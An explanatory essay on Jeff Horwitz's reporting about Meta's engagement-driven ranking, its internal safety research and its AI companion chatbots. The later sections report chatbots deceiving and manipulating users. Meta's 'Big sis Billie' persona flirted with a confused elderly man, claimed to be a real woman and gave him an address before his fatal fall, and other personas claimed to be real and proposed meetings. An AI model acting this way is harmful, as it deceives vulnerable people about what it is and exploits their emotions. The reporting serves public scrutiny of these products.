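# Jeff Horwitz on engagement optimization and AI companions

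## Who Jeff Horwitz is and where he has set out his views

Jeff Horwitz is an investigative reporter at Reuters. Since 2019 he has mostly covered Meta (called Facebook until late 2021), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He led the Wall Street Journal's Facebook Files, a 2021 series based on leaked internal research, and expanded it into a book, *Broken Code* (2023). In 2025 he obtained Meta's Content Risk Standards, the company's internal guidelines for staff and contractors on which chatbot answers are acceptable.

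In interviews, Horwitz argues that Meta measured the harm its products did and then repeatedly rejected fixes that would have reduced growth or use. More recently, he has discussed Meta's companion chatbots and the commercial pressures behind them. His views are spread across news stories, one book and interviews that were mostly about something he had just published, and he has never written them up as a theory.

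### From political reporting to Facebook

Horwitz started in business and local journalism, working at American Banker, Legal Times, the San Bernardino Sun and the Washington City Paper, among others, according to the biography in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. From 2014 to 2019 he worked on the Associated Press's Washington investigative team. In *The Failures of Facebook* (2024), an interview for the magazine of Pomona College, where he had studied, he told Silverberg that his editors assigned him to Donald Trump's candidacy in 2015 because he knew business and they thought Trump would fade quickly. The candidacy, he said, "sort of ate my career there."

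Horwitz reported painstakingly on insurance claims at Mar-a-Lago, hush-money payments, and the Ukrainian deals of Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, but he came to suspect that none of it mattered. His fullest account of this is in *Broken Code* (Hendrix, 2023), a podcast interview that shares its title with his book. The interviewer, Justin Hendrix, edits Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy. Horwitz said that the stories that got attention travelled inside one partisan echo chamber, and the rest died. Even cable television seemed to follow whatever was spreading on Twitter. He said he had not expected the world to bow down because he'd written a story, but he had stopped believing "that information was being functionally transmitted" at all. He told Silverberg that if the news system was permanently broken, he wanted to know what would replace it, and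 that maybe he should be writing about that.

Horwitz joined the Wall Street Journal in 2019 to cover Facebook, though he had never covered technology. "I would not have hired me for this," he told Hendrix. He spent the first year on basics, such as what Russian operatives had done on the platform in 2016, and whether Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy caught up in a scandal over Facebook users' data, had accomplished anything or was selling snake oil. He has since said that some of the alarm over both "didn't really hold up all that well long-term." At a Harvard talk covered by Harvard Magazine, he said that when he asked Facebook to explain how its recommendation system worked, the company answered, "Absolutely not."

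Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who worked on elections and foreign manipulation, supplied most of the material for what became the Facebook Files, more than 20,000 pages of internal research, memos and discussion. She had collected it from parts of the company well beyond her own job. Horwitz told Silverberg that most whistleblowers burn out, leave angry and only then decide to talk. He thought Haugen was very unusual because she started out convinced that she had to bring the problems to light. The Journal published the series in late 2021. Congress held hearings, Haugen testified to the Senate, and the company soon changed its name to Meta.

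*Broken Code*, which Doubleday published in November 2023, grew out of Horwitz's access to the unredacted documents. They included names, so he could contact the people who had done the research. He wanted partly to explain how such a "bizarre unique body of knowledge" had come to exist inside a company that never expected outsiders to read it.

Horwitz moved to Reuters in the middle of 2025. That August, in Hendrix (2025), *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, he said the new job was a great opportunity to change his beat and that he had "so far completely failed to take it." He had begun reporting on chatbots at the Journal and continued at Reuters. That reporting helped win Reuters the Pulitzer Prize for Beat Reporting on May 4, 2026, which he shared with Engen Tham, a correspondent in Shanghai. The Pulitzer citation is for "inventive and revelatory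 reporting on Meta" that detailed the company's willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation. The winning entry also included stories on the money Meta made from fraudulent advertising.

"Inventive" probably refers to his testing. Ax (2026), in *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations*, reports that Horwitz registered an account to a fictitious 14-year-old to see how Meta's chatbots would treat a minor, and placed advertisements for bogus get-rich-quick schemes on Facebook and Instagram. These tests matter because they don't depend on a leak. Ax also credits the stories with setting off regulatory investigations and lawsuits around the world. Reuters is describing its own work here, but Meta's spokesman did confirm that the company cut passages from its chatbot rules after Horwitz asked about them.

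Jeremy Allen White plays Horwitz in Aaron Sorkin's film *The Social Reckoning*, released in October 2026. The film lightly fictionalises events, as Cremona (2026) notes in *The Bear star explains which aspect of The Social Reckoning true story*, so its lines are not evidence of what Horwitz thinks.

### How the products work

Most of what Horwitz says assumes some knowledge of how a social media company runs its products.

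When someone opens Facebook, far more posts are waiting than anyone could read. Ranking is the automated choice of which ones that person sees and in what order. In simplified form, software gathers the candidate posts and estimates, for each, how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

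$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted chance of action $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Posts with the highest scores go to the top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1 and a comment counts 15. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. A post that starts a quarrel, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment, scores 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49 and ranks above the photo. Giving comments a large weight can therefore promote quarrels even if nobody at the company wants more of them.

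Meta's feeds once ranked mainly posts from friends and from pages a user followed. Much of the feed now consists of what Meta calls "unconnected content," posts from strangers that the company's software selects. In *The ins and outs of reporting on Facebook* (2024), an interview for the radio programme Marketplace, Horwitz told Jamali that this leaves the products with "no resemblance" to the Facebook and Instagram of a decade earlier.

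The likes, comments and shares in that formula are forms of engagement, which is measured use of a product and also includes time spent, clicks and return visits. Meta sells advertising, so it wants engagement. Horwitz explains in one of the stories that The Pulitzer Prizes reprint that businesses bid for ad space in an online auction, and that Meta's software matches the ads to each user's interests. A person who scrolls for longer passes more ad slots, and every click gives Meta another clue to what that person might buy. Engagement optimization means choosing product changes and ranking rules because they raise these measures of use.

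Horwitz questions the innocent view that people use more of what they like, and that engagement is therefore a fair measure of how well a product serves them. "Not so fast," he told Silverberg. He says Facebook more or less adopted this view, defining what was good for users as whatever made them use the product more. Much of his case depends on the difference between using a product and being better off for it.

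Meta runs experiments to find out which changes raise engagement. It gives a random sample of users a new button or a different ranking rule, leaves everyone else alone and compares the two groups. Because the users are chosen at random, a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the change itself. Horwitz told Hendrix that a data scientist could take a tenth of a percent of the users in one country and immediately have an experiment on 50,000 people. This scale is hard to match elsewhere. A team that counts only comments will see a rise in comments but miss a rise in abuse, so a careful team also tracks a guardrail, a second measure that shows damage a gain on the first would hide.

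Much of the research that Haugen copied came from integrity staff, Meta's name for employees who study and reduce harm on its platforms. These engineers, data scientists and social scientists build software that detects rule-breaking posts, study how harmful material spreads and propose changes to the product. They also track prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta hired them in large numbers after the 2016 election and the scandals that followed, when a survey measure named "Cares About You" began to fall. Horwitz calls that hiring "a little bit forced and panic-driven," but says it produced a massive team of extremely intelligent people with data no other social scientists had. Meta later laid many of them off.

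Hendrix points out that *Broken Code* covers Facebook mostly through the integrity work. Horwitz's picture of the company is therefore largely that of the employees who did this work. He is very well informed about the harms they found and the fixes they proposed, but he has much less access to the reasoning of the executives who rejected those fixes. Hendrix's last question to him was whether he would ever get to talk to Zuckerberg again.

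An AI companion, a newer product, is a chatbot with a name, a picture and a personality, built for social or romantic conversation. Meta's platforms offer thousands, most of which users made from a Meta template. People have to seek out and register for the rival services Replika and Character.AI, but Horwitz told Hendrix that Meta's companions are "just literally in your inbox," alongside messages from family and friends.

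### From what Facebook removes to what it amplifies

For years, debate about Facebook was mostly about which posts the company took down or left up, and whether it was being fair. Horwitz first focused on these questions too, but he told Jamali that a speech changed his mind.

In October 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave a speech at Georgetown University in defence of free expression. Facebook users posted about 40,000 comments on the speech, many of them heckling him. Facebook didn't delete any comments, but Horwitz said it displayed only those that contained words such as "thank you," "love" and "congratulations," so the heckling could be found only by scraping them all.

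This is weak evidence about Facebook in general, because it concerns one comment section and a filter that Horwitz himself called "extremely crude", which has little in common with the system that ranks the main feed. He offered it as the moment he realized he should be asking which voices get picked up, by what mechanics and in whose interest, rather than "What did they remove?"

Asking why a post was amplified, rather than whether it should be removed, shifts responsibility towards the company. Suppose a false rumour reaches five million people. If the issue is removal, the person who wrote it is at fault, Facebook is at worst slow to act, and any remedy looks like censorship. But explaining why the software showed the rumour to five million people instead of fifty involves weights, buttons and tests that the company controls. This is why Horwitz could tell Jamali that problems people describe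 as intractable features of social media are "eminently solvable, or at least heavily mitigatable." He regards them as the results of product, design and investment choices.

It also makes reporting harder. Almost nobody outside Meta can check why a post appeared in a given feed, or what happened when the company tried a different rule on some of its users, whereas anyone can check whether a post is still up. Horwitz's argument therefore needs internal documents, which a complaint about moderation does not, and he told Jamali that Meta cracked down on employees' access to such information in the wake of the book.

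### The interviews and their limits

Horwitz has set out his own views mostly in seven interviews and talks. These include interviews on *The Journal*, a podcast from his former newspaper, and *7am*, an Australian daily news podcast.

| Date | Where | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Hendrix, Tech Policy Press | *Broken Code*, integrity staff, product tests |
| January 2024 | Jamali, Marketplace | Amplification, employee dissent, secrecy |
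| Early 2024 | Talk at Harvard's Kennedy School, reported by Harvard Magazine | Growth against safety, child protection |
| Spring 2024 | Silverberg, Pomona College Magazine | Zuckerberg's role, Haugen, his own career |
| May 2025 | *The Journal* | Meta's AI companions |
| August 2025 | Hendrix, Tech Policy Press | Content Risk Standards, a death linked to a chatbot |
| August 2025, rebroadcast January 2026 | *7am* | Meta's AI companions |

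Douek and Jurecic also interviewed Horwitz about the Journal's series in *Inside the Facebook Files*. Craig (2025) interviewed him about AI companions in *Meta's Race to Popularize AI-Powered 'Digital Companions' Is Raising Concern*, an April episode of a Journal podcast. On October 23, 2026, he was the guest on the Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode *Meta Had A Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams*, which covered the week's news, including Rhode Island's lawsuit over scam advertising.

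Nearly all of these interviews accompany a book or a new story, and the second Tech Policy Press interview took place on the day his chatbot stories came out. Horwitz explains his findings quickly, often with a joke, and the interviewer chooses the questions, so some of the framing is the interviewer's. For example, Jamali suggested that many people inside Facebook wanted to do the right thing and couldn't because of the person leading them. Horwitz agreed ("that is certainly true"), which is weaker evidence of his view than if he had raised the point himself. But he went on to say in his own words that the platform represents the desires of the people who control it, "one person more than anyone else."

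He also told Hendrix that he is "supposed to avoid opinion" as a news reporter, though he gives opinions fairly often. Right after saying this, he called the dead man's family "pretty awesome," and he is blunt about what went wrong at Meta and why. He says much less about what anyone should do. When asked where to draw the line for chatbots, he expected no easy answers, and he later said he wasn't sure he had "a strong sense of what the rules should be," only that having none was very uncomfortable.

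Child safety is the exception. At Harvard he called it "a better hill to fight on" than misinformation, where restrictions raise free-speech questions that make people squeamish. He said the right restrictions for men who build followings by posting stolen pictures of little girls are "all of them." But Harvard Magazine found him lukewarm when a fellow panellist, who had once worked on Facebook's trust and safety team, asked about the Kids Online Safety Act. That bill in Congress would require platforms to take reasonable measures against harms such as bullying and sexual exploitation. He was more hopeful about what Facebook's researchers had already learned, including that even slightly limiting the spread of problem posts meaningfully reduces disinformation.

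## His case that Meta put growth ahead of its own safety research

By Horwitz's account, Facebook in its early years launched whatever raised its metrics and showed little curiosity about side effects. The integrity staff it hired after 2016 traced many of the harms to particular features and ranking rules, and worked out changes that would reduce them. But the changes also made people use the product less. Horwitz told Silverberg that Meta, "and in particular Mark Zuckerberg," would not accept that, and much of what the staff had learned went unused. He thinks the later layoffs came partly because the company had begun to see these employees as "a fifth column."

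The first half of this story could describe almost any fast-growing company. The accusation is in the second half, and it holds only if the fixes worked, the executives knew they worked, and they rejected them because they would reduce engagement.

### The price of a fix

In a Harvard talk covered by Harvard Magazine, Horwitz said that a change that cut misinformation by 30 percent but reduced daily active usage by 0.1 percent was "dead on arrival." He admitted that this sounded hyperbolic, but insisted that it was "not theoretical" and that Facebook's leaders "repeatedly did make those decisions."

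Daily active usage most naturally means daily active users, the people who open Facebook on a given day. Facebook (2020) counted 1.66 billion of them on average in December 2019, so 0.1 percent is about 1.66 million people. The count had grown by 9 percent in a year, or about 375,000 people a day, so Facebook would have made up the loss in less than five days. Even if the whole company's revenue had fallen in proportion, Facebook would have lost about $71 million of its $70.7 billion annual revenue, or about nine hours' worth.

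He introduced the 30 percent with the word "say," so the figures illustrate a kind of decision and don't come from a particular test. The size of the loss is plausible, since the publisher's summary of *Broken Code* describes such losses as "often measured in tenths of a percent of user engagement." The example doesn't show how many similar trades the company faced. An executive who accepted ten of them would lose 1 percent of users, or 16.6 million people, and it isn't unreasonable for someone running the company to worry about that.

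*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a real decision of this kind. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions," or MSI. An internal point system gave one point to a like, five to an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 to a significant comment, message or reshare. Part of the ranking formula, "downstream MSI," moved a post up a user's feed if the software predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would share it or comment on it.

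Tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to go further. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

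This is close to what Horwitz alleges, since staff brought a tested fix to the chief executive and he made its wider use conditional on engagement. It is also milder than the Harvard example. Stepanov was summarising a meeting, and Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for how much misinformation the wider change would have prevented, or for what effect on engagement Zuckerberg counted as material. Facebook had already accepted the tradeoff for civic and health posts, where lies probably do the most damage. Nearly a year and a half after the memo, it began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. Facebook narrowed the fix and delayed the rest, so it would be too simple to call this a refusal.

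Engagement wasn't always the stated reason. According to Time, staff proposed that same month to down-rank pages that pursued "manufactured virality." After feedback from Zuckerberg, they dropped the work in favour of projects with a "clearer integrity impact."

### What the researchers found

For about its first 15 years, Facebook couldn't see how its growth experiments affected hate speech. Horwitz told Hendrix that the company didn't have working programs to detect hate speech automatically, called classifiers, as a guardrail on these tests until late 2019. Once staff had the guardrail, they realized that the previous six months of growth work had been undoing the integrity team's improvements to ranking.

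Nobody noticed, probably because each launch had only a small effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that integrity staff cut views of hate speech by 5 percent, and growth teams then launch ten features that each raise them by half a percent. Together the launches cancel the improvement, though none looks alarming on its own.

Horwitz said the date "absolutely floored" him. He gave no figure for the size of the effect, and the episode is better evidence that Facebook didn't know about the conflict than that it refused to fix it. Still, Facebook had measured growth closely for years without building a way to measure its negative effects.

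Another problem was that the platform counted actions, so someone who wrote 100 comments in an hour had 100 times the influence of someone who wrote one. Horwitz compared this to a voting machine that lets people vote again as soon as they've finished. Meta disliked limiting this kind of activity. In one case from the book, one user sent 400,000 invitations to groups for the QAnon conspiracy movement in six months, about 2,200 a day.

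A data scientist on the team responsible for new friend connections told his colleagues that half of all friending activity came from people who sent more than 100 requests a day. Horwitz's reaction was "That's spam." The team had been building its tools to push people who sent 50 requests to send even more, because getting a few motivated users to do more is easier than interesting everyone else. In Horwitz's telling, the data scientist's colleagues asked for proof that this was a problem and wondered whether people in the developing world had different concepts of friendship. New users who send 100 requests once while importing an address book can hardly account for half of all friending.

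Facebook had a way to reduce the influence of heavy users as early as 2017. *A Gumshoe Reporter's Revealing Behind-the-Scenes Look at Facebook* (Barrett, 2024) recounts the story from *Broken Code*. The fix, "Sparing Sharing," reduced the distribution of posts that were disproportionately popular with hyperactive users and produced "integrity gains almost across the board." Joel Kaplan, the company's chief Washington lobbyist, objected that it would hurt conservative publishers and activists most. Zuckerberg listened to a pitch for ten minutes, then told staff to launch it with 80 percent less weight and not to bring him something like it again. If the book is right, this is the clearest case of an executive cutting back a fix that worked. But the objection on record was political, so it is weaker evidence that growth was the reason.

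Facebook's internal research found that the more often people reshared a post, the less likely it was to be true and the more likely it was to be sensational. One plausible reason is that people are more likely to pass on an outrageous post than a dull, accurate one, so the outrageous post keeps spreading and soon reaches people who have never heard of whoever wrote it. In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting these "deep reshares," which he defined as posts whose viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster.

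Publishers and politicians also adapted to the weights. Hagey and Horwitz quote an internal report in which one Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 percent. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that divisive posts went viral while articles on self-care and animals had trouble spreading. Peretti had an interest in attacking the change because BuzzFeed was losing traffic from it, while the Polish party had less obvious reason to admit that its own posts had become more negative.

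### Why he distrusts prevalence

Meta often defends its record by citing the low prevalence of rule-breaking content. Horwitz thinks this measure makes some sense but misses a lot. Software has to recognise a violation before anyone can count it, and a user can get around a rule against a slur by putting a star in the middle of the word. An average also hides how concentrated exposure is, since a small amount of misinformation may all go to people who already believe that Anthony Fauci, a leading US health official during the pandemic, is trying to murder their children.

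People can encounter hate speech regularly even when its prevalence is low. In a 2021 essay that SmartCompany republished, Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, wrote that hate speech made up seven or eight of every 10,000 views. At that rate, a hypothetical user who sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week, would come across hate speech about once a week.

Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook employee who returned as a consultant, ran a user survey called Bad Emotional Experience Feedback, or BEEF. One question was whether the user had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and one in eight users under 16 said yes. Horwitz says that Meta was at the same time publishing statistics in which sexual exploitation was too rare to measure.

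Both numbers can be right. A teenager who reports an advance may mean a private message that the prevalence figures leave out, or one that broke no rule, and survey respondents don't all define an advance the same way. But a parent deciding whether to let a child use the product would want Bejar's number. Horwitz paraphrases Bejar as warning the company that it had built a system that gave it "the numbers you want to see."

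### Ignorance, then choice

Horwitz thinks this began as a competitive strategy rather than malice. He says Zuckerberg realized, correctly, that social media was a new world with "a land grab to be had." A company that thought carefully about each feature would have lost to one that launched whatever made the number on a chart go up. Facebook won that way and then found the habit hard to give up. Employees complained that the way to get ahead was to be an "arsonist fireman," who builds something that catches fire and then takes credit for putting it out. Things broke constantly. After the 2020 election, a filter for viral rule-breaking posts failed without anyone noticing, and Facebook let through bad content that had received 8 billion views worldwide by January 20.

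Horwitz has "a lot of sympathy" for people who didn't foresee what the product would do. He told Hendrix that nobody would have launched the reshare button knowing that it made misinformation rise as posts travelled. He is much less forgiving about what happened after the researchers reported back.

In his harshest example, Horwitz says that as soon as the result of the 2020 election was in, Zuckerberg ordered staff not to shut down or study groups that denied it. Samidh Chakrabarti, the head of the civic integrity team, wrote to human resources that Guy Rosen, the head of integrity, had told him the reason was that paying attention to the problem would put pressure on Facebook to do something about it. If Chakrabarti's account is accurate, the company had by then chosen not to learn about the problem.

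Meta's fear of a public dispute seems to explain that order better than a desire for engagement does. Horwitz allowed for this at Harvard, where he described "a kind of bias toward doing nothing," because leaving up 100 bad posts by a public figure hurts the company less than taking down one that was more or less acceptable. His evidence therefore suggests that Meta wanted both to keep people on the product and to avoid fights with powerful people, and "growth over safety" describes only the first motive.

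### Clegg's reply

Clegg (2021) made the best case for Facebook, on the company's behalf, in *You and the Algorithm*. He objected that critics treat users as powerless victims. He compared the feed to a dinner for which one partner buys the ingredients and the other cooks. Facebook decides the order of the posts, but most of them come from friends, pages and groups the user picked, so the feed is "shaped heavily by your choices and actions."

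Clegg also argued that hatred was bad for Facebook's business because advertisers don't want their brands next to it. Several well-known companies had boycotted Facebook over it the summer before. He could also point to the 2018 change, in which Facebook deliberately gave up engagement, cutting the time people spent on it by 50 million hours a day.

In a passage quoted in DT Next's *People need to make peace with machines, says Nick Clegg*, Clegg blamed society's divisions on "deeper and more complex societal forces." He also wrote that we need to look at ourselves in the mirror. As Horwitz sums up the company's position, bad things happen offline and naturally turn up online too.

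Horwitz calls this "totally true," but it doesn't show how much Facebook's own choices add. In answer to the claim that users get what they choose, he says internal research "routinely found" that they did not want many of the choices Facebook was making for them. They wanted information from reliable sources and more active enforcement of the company's rules. Users who pick their friends and pages haven't necessarily agreed to how Facebook ranks them, and the dinner comparison is less apt now that so much of the feed comes from strangers. Horwitz gave no figures for the surveys, though, and people may give more respectable answers in a survey than their clicks would suggest.

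The 50 million hours were a smaller sacrifice than they appear, because Facebook gave up time spent on the platform to protect other kinds of engagement. The documents Hagey and Horwitz obtained show that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually leave. After the change, time spent fell as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved.

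Clegg also cited research showing that polarisation in the United States had risen most among the groups least likely to use social media. Citing the book, Barrett writes that company researchers had warned Clegg in 2020 not to use this argument about the elderly, because "internal research points to an opposite conclusion." Older people spent less time on Facebook but saw far more false information there. This undermines the assumption that light users had little exposure, although it doesn't show that Facebook polarised them. Meta told Horwitz that Clegg's essay was meant to show that research on the topic is mixed.

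### What outside experiments found

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people want what engagement ranking shows them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

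The posts that Twitter's ranking selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than the newest posts, each by a modest 0.24 standard deviations, and they expressed more anger, by 0.47. Users valued the political posts it selected less than the newest ones, by 0.18, but valued its selections overall very slightly more, by 0.06. These results support Horwitz on politics and give Clegg a little support on everything else. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, hostility fell mainly because posts from the other side disappeared, so asking users isn't a perfect cure either.

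The biggest experiments on Facebook itself fit Horwitz's case less well. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes how Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta's researchers to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months around the election, they showed some of these users the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content on Facebook. But they saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not change significantly.

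A second experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), removed all reshares from some users' feeds. Those users saw less untrustworthy news and clicked and reacted less, much as Horwitz's account would predict. They also knew less about the news, because more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones. Polarisation again did not change.

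The first experiment has a flaw. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the normal feed during the study to reduce election falsehoods. Guess's team had reported 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the normal feed than in the newest-first feed. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 percent around the time of the changes, so these temporary measures may explain much of the gap. Meta says it was open about them, according to Courthouse News. The dates don't match exactly, and other things were happening that autumn, but the drop fits Horwitz's claim that Facebook could reduce misinformation through ranking when it decided to. The lack of any detected effect on attitudes is harder for him to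 explain, though three months in one country can't rule out slower effects.

William Brady and colleagues have since tried something close to Sparing Sharing. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that they assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a newest-first feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Users of the third feed, which down-ranked extremely frequent posters and toxic posts, saw less toxic content than those with engagement ranking and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more.

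Bluesky's users lean left, and nobody's advertising revenue depended on the result. Brady's team also found that engagement ranking made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared, but with roughly 670 people in each group, they could not have detected a change of 0.1 percent, the size of loss Horwitz says Meta's leaders would not accept. The finding therefore doesn't show that Facebook could have dropped engagement ranking without a loss of that size.

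## How he connects social media's failures to AI companions

Meta's first chatbots were cautious, which is surprising given Horwitz's account of early Facebook. In The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), he reported that the company began with strict limits on racy conversation because its products are for all ages and it makes its money from advertisers. Meanwhile, start-ups were filling app stores with companions that produced sexual text and images on request. Horwitz's argument about AI companions starts with how Meta gave up this caution.

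### Why Meta loosened its chatbots

In 2023 Defcon, a major hacker conference, hosted a competition to make companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was far less likely than its rivals' to stray into unscripted or sexual territory, but it was also more boring. According to people familiar with the episode, product managers afterwards told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta then loosened the limits, exempting romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

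Meta went ahead with the exception even though staff warned that it would give underage users access to sexual role-play and adults access to sexualised bots posing as minors.

In autumn 2024 Zuckerberg pushed again. According to employees who spoke to Horwitz, Zuckerberg wanted to know why the bots couldn't use people's profile data in conversation, message their creators first or join a video call as a friend would, and why they needed such strict limits on what they said. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he reportedly told managers. This was about a year after Meta made the role-play exception, so it isn't direct evidence of the reason for it, but it does show that he feared letting rivals build the next big social product. A bot that messages first works much like a phone notification, bringing people back to the app.

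By then, safety staff knew that Zuckerberg would not give up romance altogether. They asked Meta to stop bots from impersonating minors and to keep underage users away from bots capable of sexual role-play. At first he vetoed a proposal to limit companions to older teenagers. After a long lobbying campaign that drew in more senior executives, he agreed to block registered teen accounts from bots that other users had made. Meta denies that he resisted safeguards.

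Users had a part in this too. Meta's product staff tried without success to steer people towards planning holidays, talking about sports and getting help with history homework, but people mostly wanted companionship, often with a romantic side. Clegg's defence of the feed, that users get what they choose, is more convincing here, since someone who seeks out a bot named "My Girlfriend" presumably wants romance, but it is much less convincing for users who never asked for it.

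### What the Content Risk Standards allowed

A chatbot's underlying model can answer the same message in many ways. Put simply, staff and contractors train it by reviewing sample answers and adjusting the model to make bad ones less likely. To decide which answers were bad, they could use Meta's Content Risk Standards, a document of more than 200 pages that contained example prompts with acceptable and unacceptable answers, often with a reason. In one of the stories that The Pulitzer Prizes reprint, Horwitz reported that, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

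Answers labeled "acceptable" in the document were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable." Horwitz explained to Hendrix that the label meant "we're not going to mess with the model" because of an answer that was maybe a little unfortunate. Trainers were therefore meant to leave the model alone if it gave a flirtatious answer marked acceptable, but they weren't instructed to make it flirt.

In 7am's *‘Meta AI killed my relative’* (2026), a repeat of the August 2025 interview, Horwitz said employees had told him that Meta intentionally designed the capacity for romance into its basic chatbot. If the employees are right, Meta added the flirting deliberately and then gave its trainers little reason to remove it.

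Meta's standards permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. They forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so whoever wrote the passage had deliberately set the limit there. Meta removed the permission after Horwitz asked about it, and says it was an error that contradicted company policy. Horwitz told 7am that whether the permission was ever official may be "something of an academic distinction," because the staff who trained the models were using this document to do it.

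The document allowed a bot to tell someone that doctors typically treat stage 4 colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals, because no Meta policy required information to be true. Other entries were oddly precise, such as one that suggested deflecting a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Yet Horwitz found no restriction in the document on bots claiming to be real people or inviting users to meet.

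When his stories came out, Meta had not changed the provisions on false information or on romantic role-play with adults. Cole (2026) later reported in *No One Is Like This* that Muse, Meta's newer AI, sexted while role-playing as real people.

### Thongbue Wongbandue and Big sis Billie

In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (2025), Horwitz told the story of Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, whose friends called him Bue. A stroke in 2017 had ended Bue's career, and by early 2025, at 76, he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Apart from his family, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand.

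Meta itself created "Big sis Billie," one of 28 AI characters it launched in autumn 2023. Many were tied to celebrities, and Billie had the face of the model Kendall Jenner and the role of a supportive older sister. People didn't use the characters much, and Meta deleted them in less than a year. But it left a version of Billie on Messenger, with a different woman's picture and the same opening lines. Horwitz told 7am that he didn't understand why and wasn't sure everyone at Meta did either. He called the bot "almost vestigial," so Meta probably wasn't actively refining it to keep people talking, and it flirted because Meta's chatbots in general did.

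Bue's first message was the letter "T," apparently a typo. The whole conversation was only about a thousand words long. He at first treated the bot, Billie, as his sister, and told her that he'd had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked her. He never asked for romantic role-play. The bot flirted from the start, said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and proposed coming to see him that weekend. He suggested visiting her instead, and repeatedly asked whether she was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" the bot replied. When he asked where she lived, it gave him a New York address and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

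On March 25, 2025, Bue packed a suitcase and said he was going to see a friend in New York. His family spent the day trying to keep him at home. They called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. That evening he jogged off toward the train station and fell in the dark near a car park in New Brunswick, injuring his head and neck. He died on March 28, after three days on life support. His family didn't learn who he had planned to meet until they looked through his phone the day after the fall.

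Horwitz told 7am that the story involves "a tremendous amount of bad luck." A frail, confused man could have fallen the same way on any errand, but he was hurrying to the station that night because a chatbot had told him it was a real woman and was waiting for him.

Linda couldn't believe that her husband was the only person in this situation. Horwitz said that with "a few billion opportunities," it was hard to think she was wrong. That scale is a reason to expect other cases, though we can't infer from it how many there have been. Reuters was able to check whether the bot's behaviour was a one-off. Four months after Bue died, one of its reporters chatted with Billie and other Meta personas. They still offered themselves as love interests unless he firmly turned them down, and they often claimed to be real and suggested meeting. Billie invited him to an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan. Meta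 declined to comment on the death or to explain why it lets bots tell users they are real people.

### What carries over from the feed

Horwitz made the connection to social media most directly on 7am, when the host, Ruby Jones, asked whether the chatbots fitted with everything else he knew about Meta.

Earlier in the interview he had called engagement "the currency of social media," and people absorbed in talking to a bot spend longer on the product. Romance suits this purpose very well because we think so much about our love lives, and being told that someone loves us keeps us coming back. Meta wasn't showing ads in these chats at the time. He thought it was following the model it had grown up with, before working out how the chats would make money.

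Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, put this more harshly in Horwitz's story. She said the best way to sustain usage is to "prey on our deepest desires to be seen, to be validated." Lee knows the incentives well, but she left the company in 2023, so she has no firsthand knowledge of Zuckerberg's meetings the following year.

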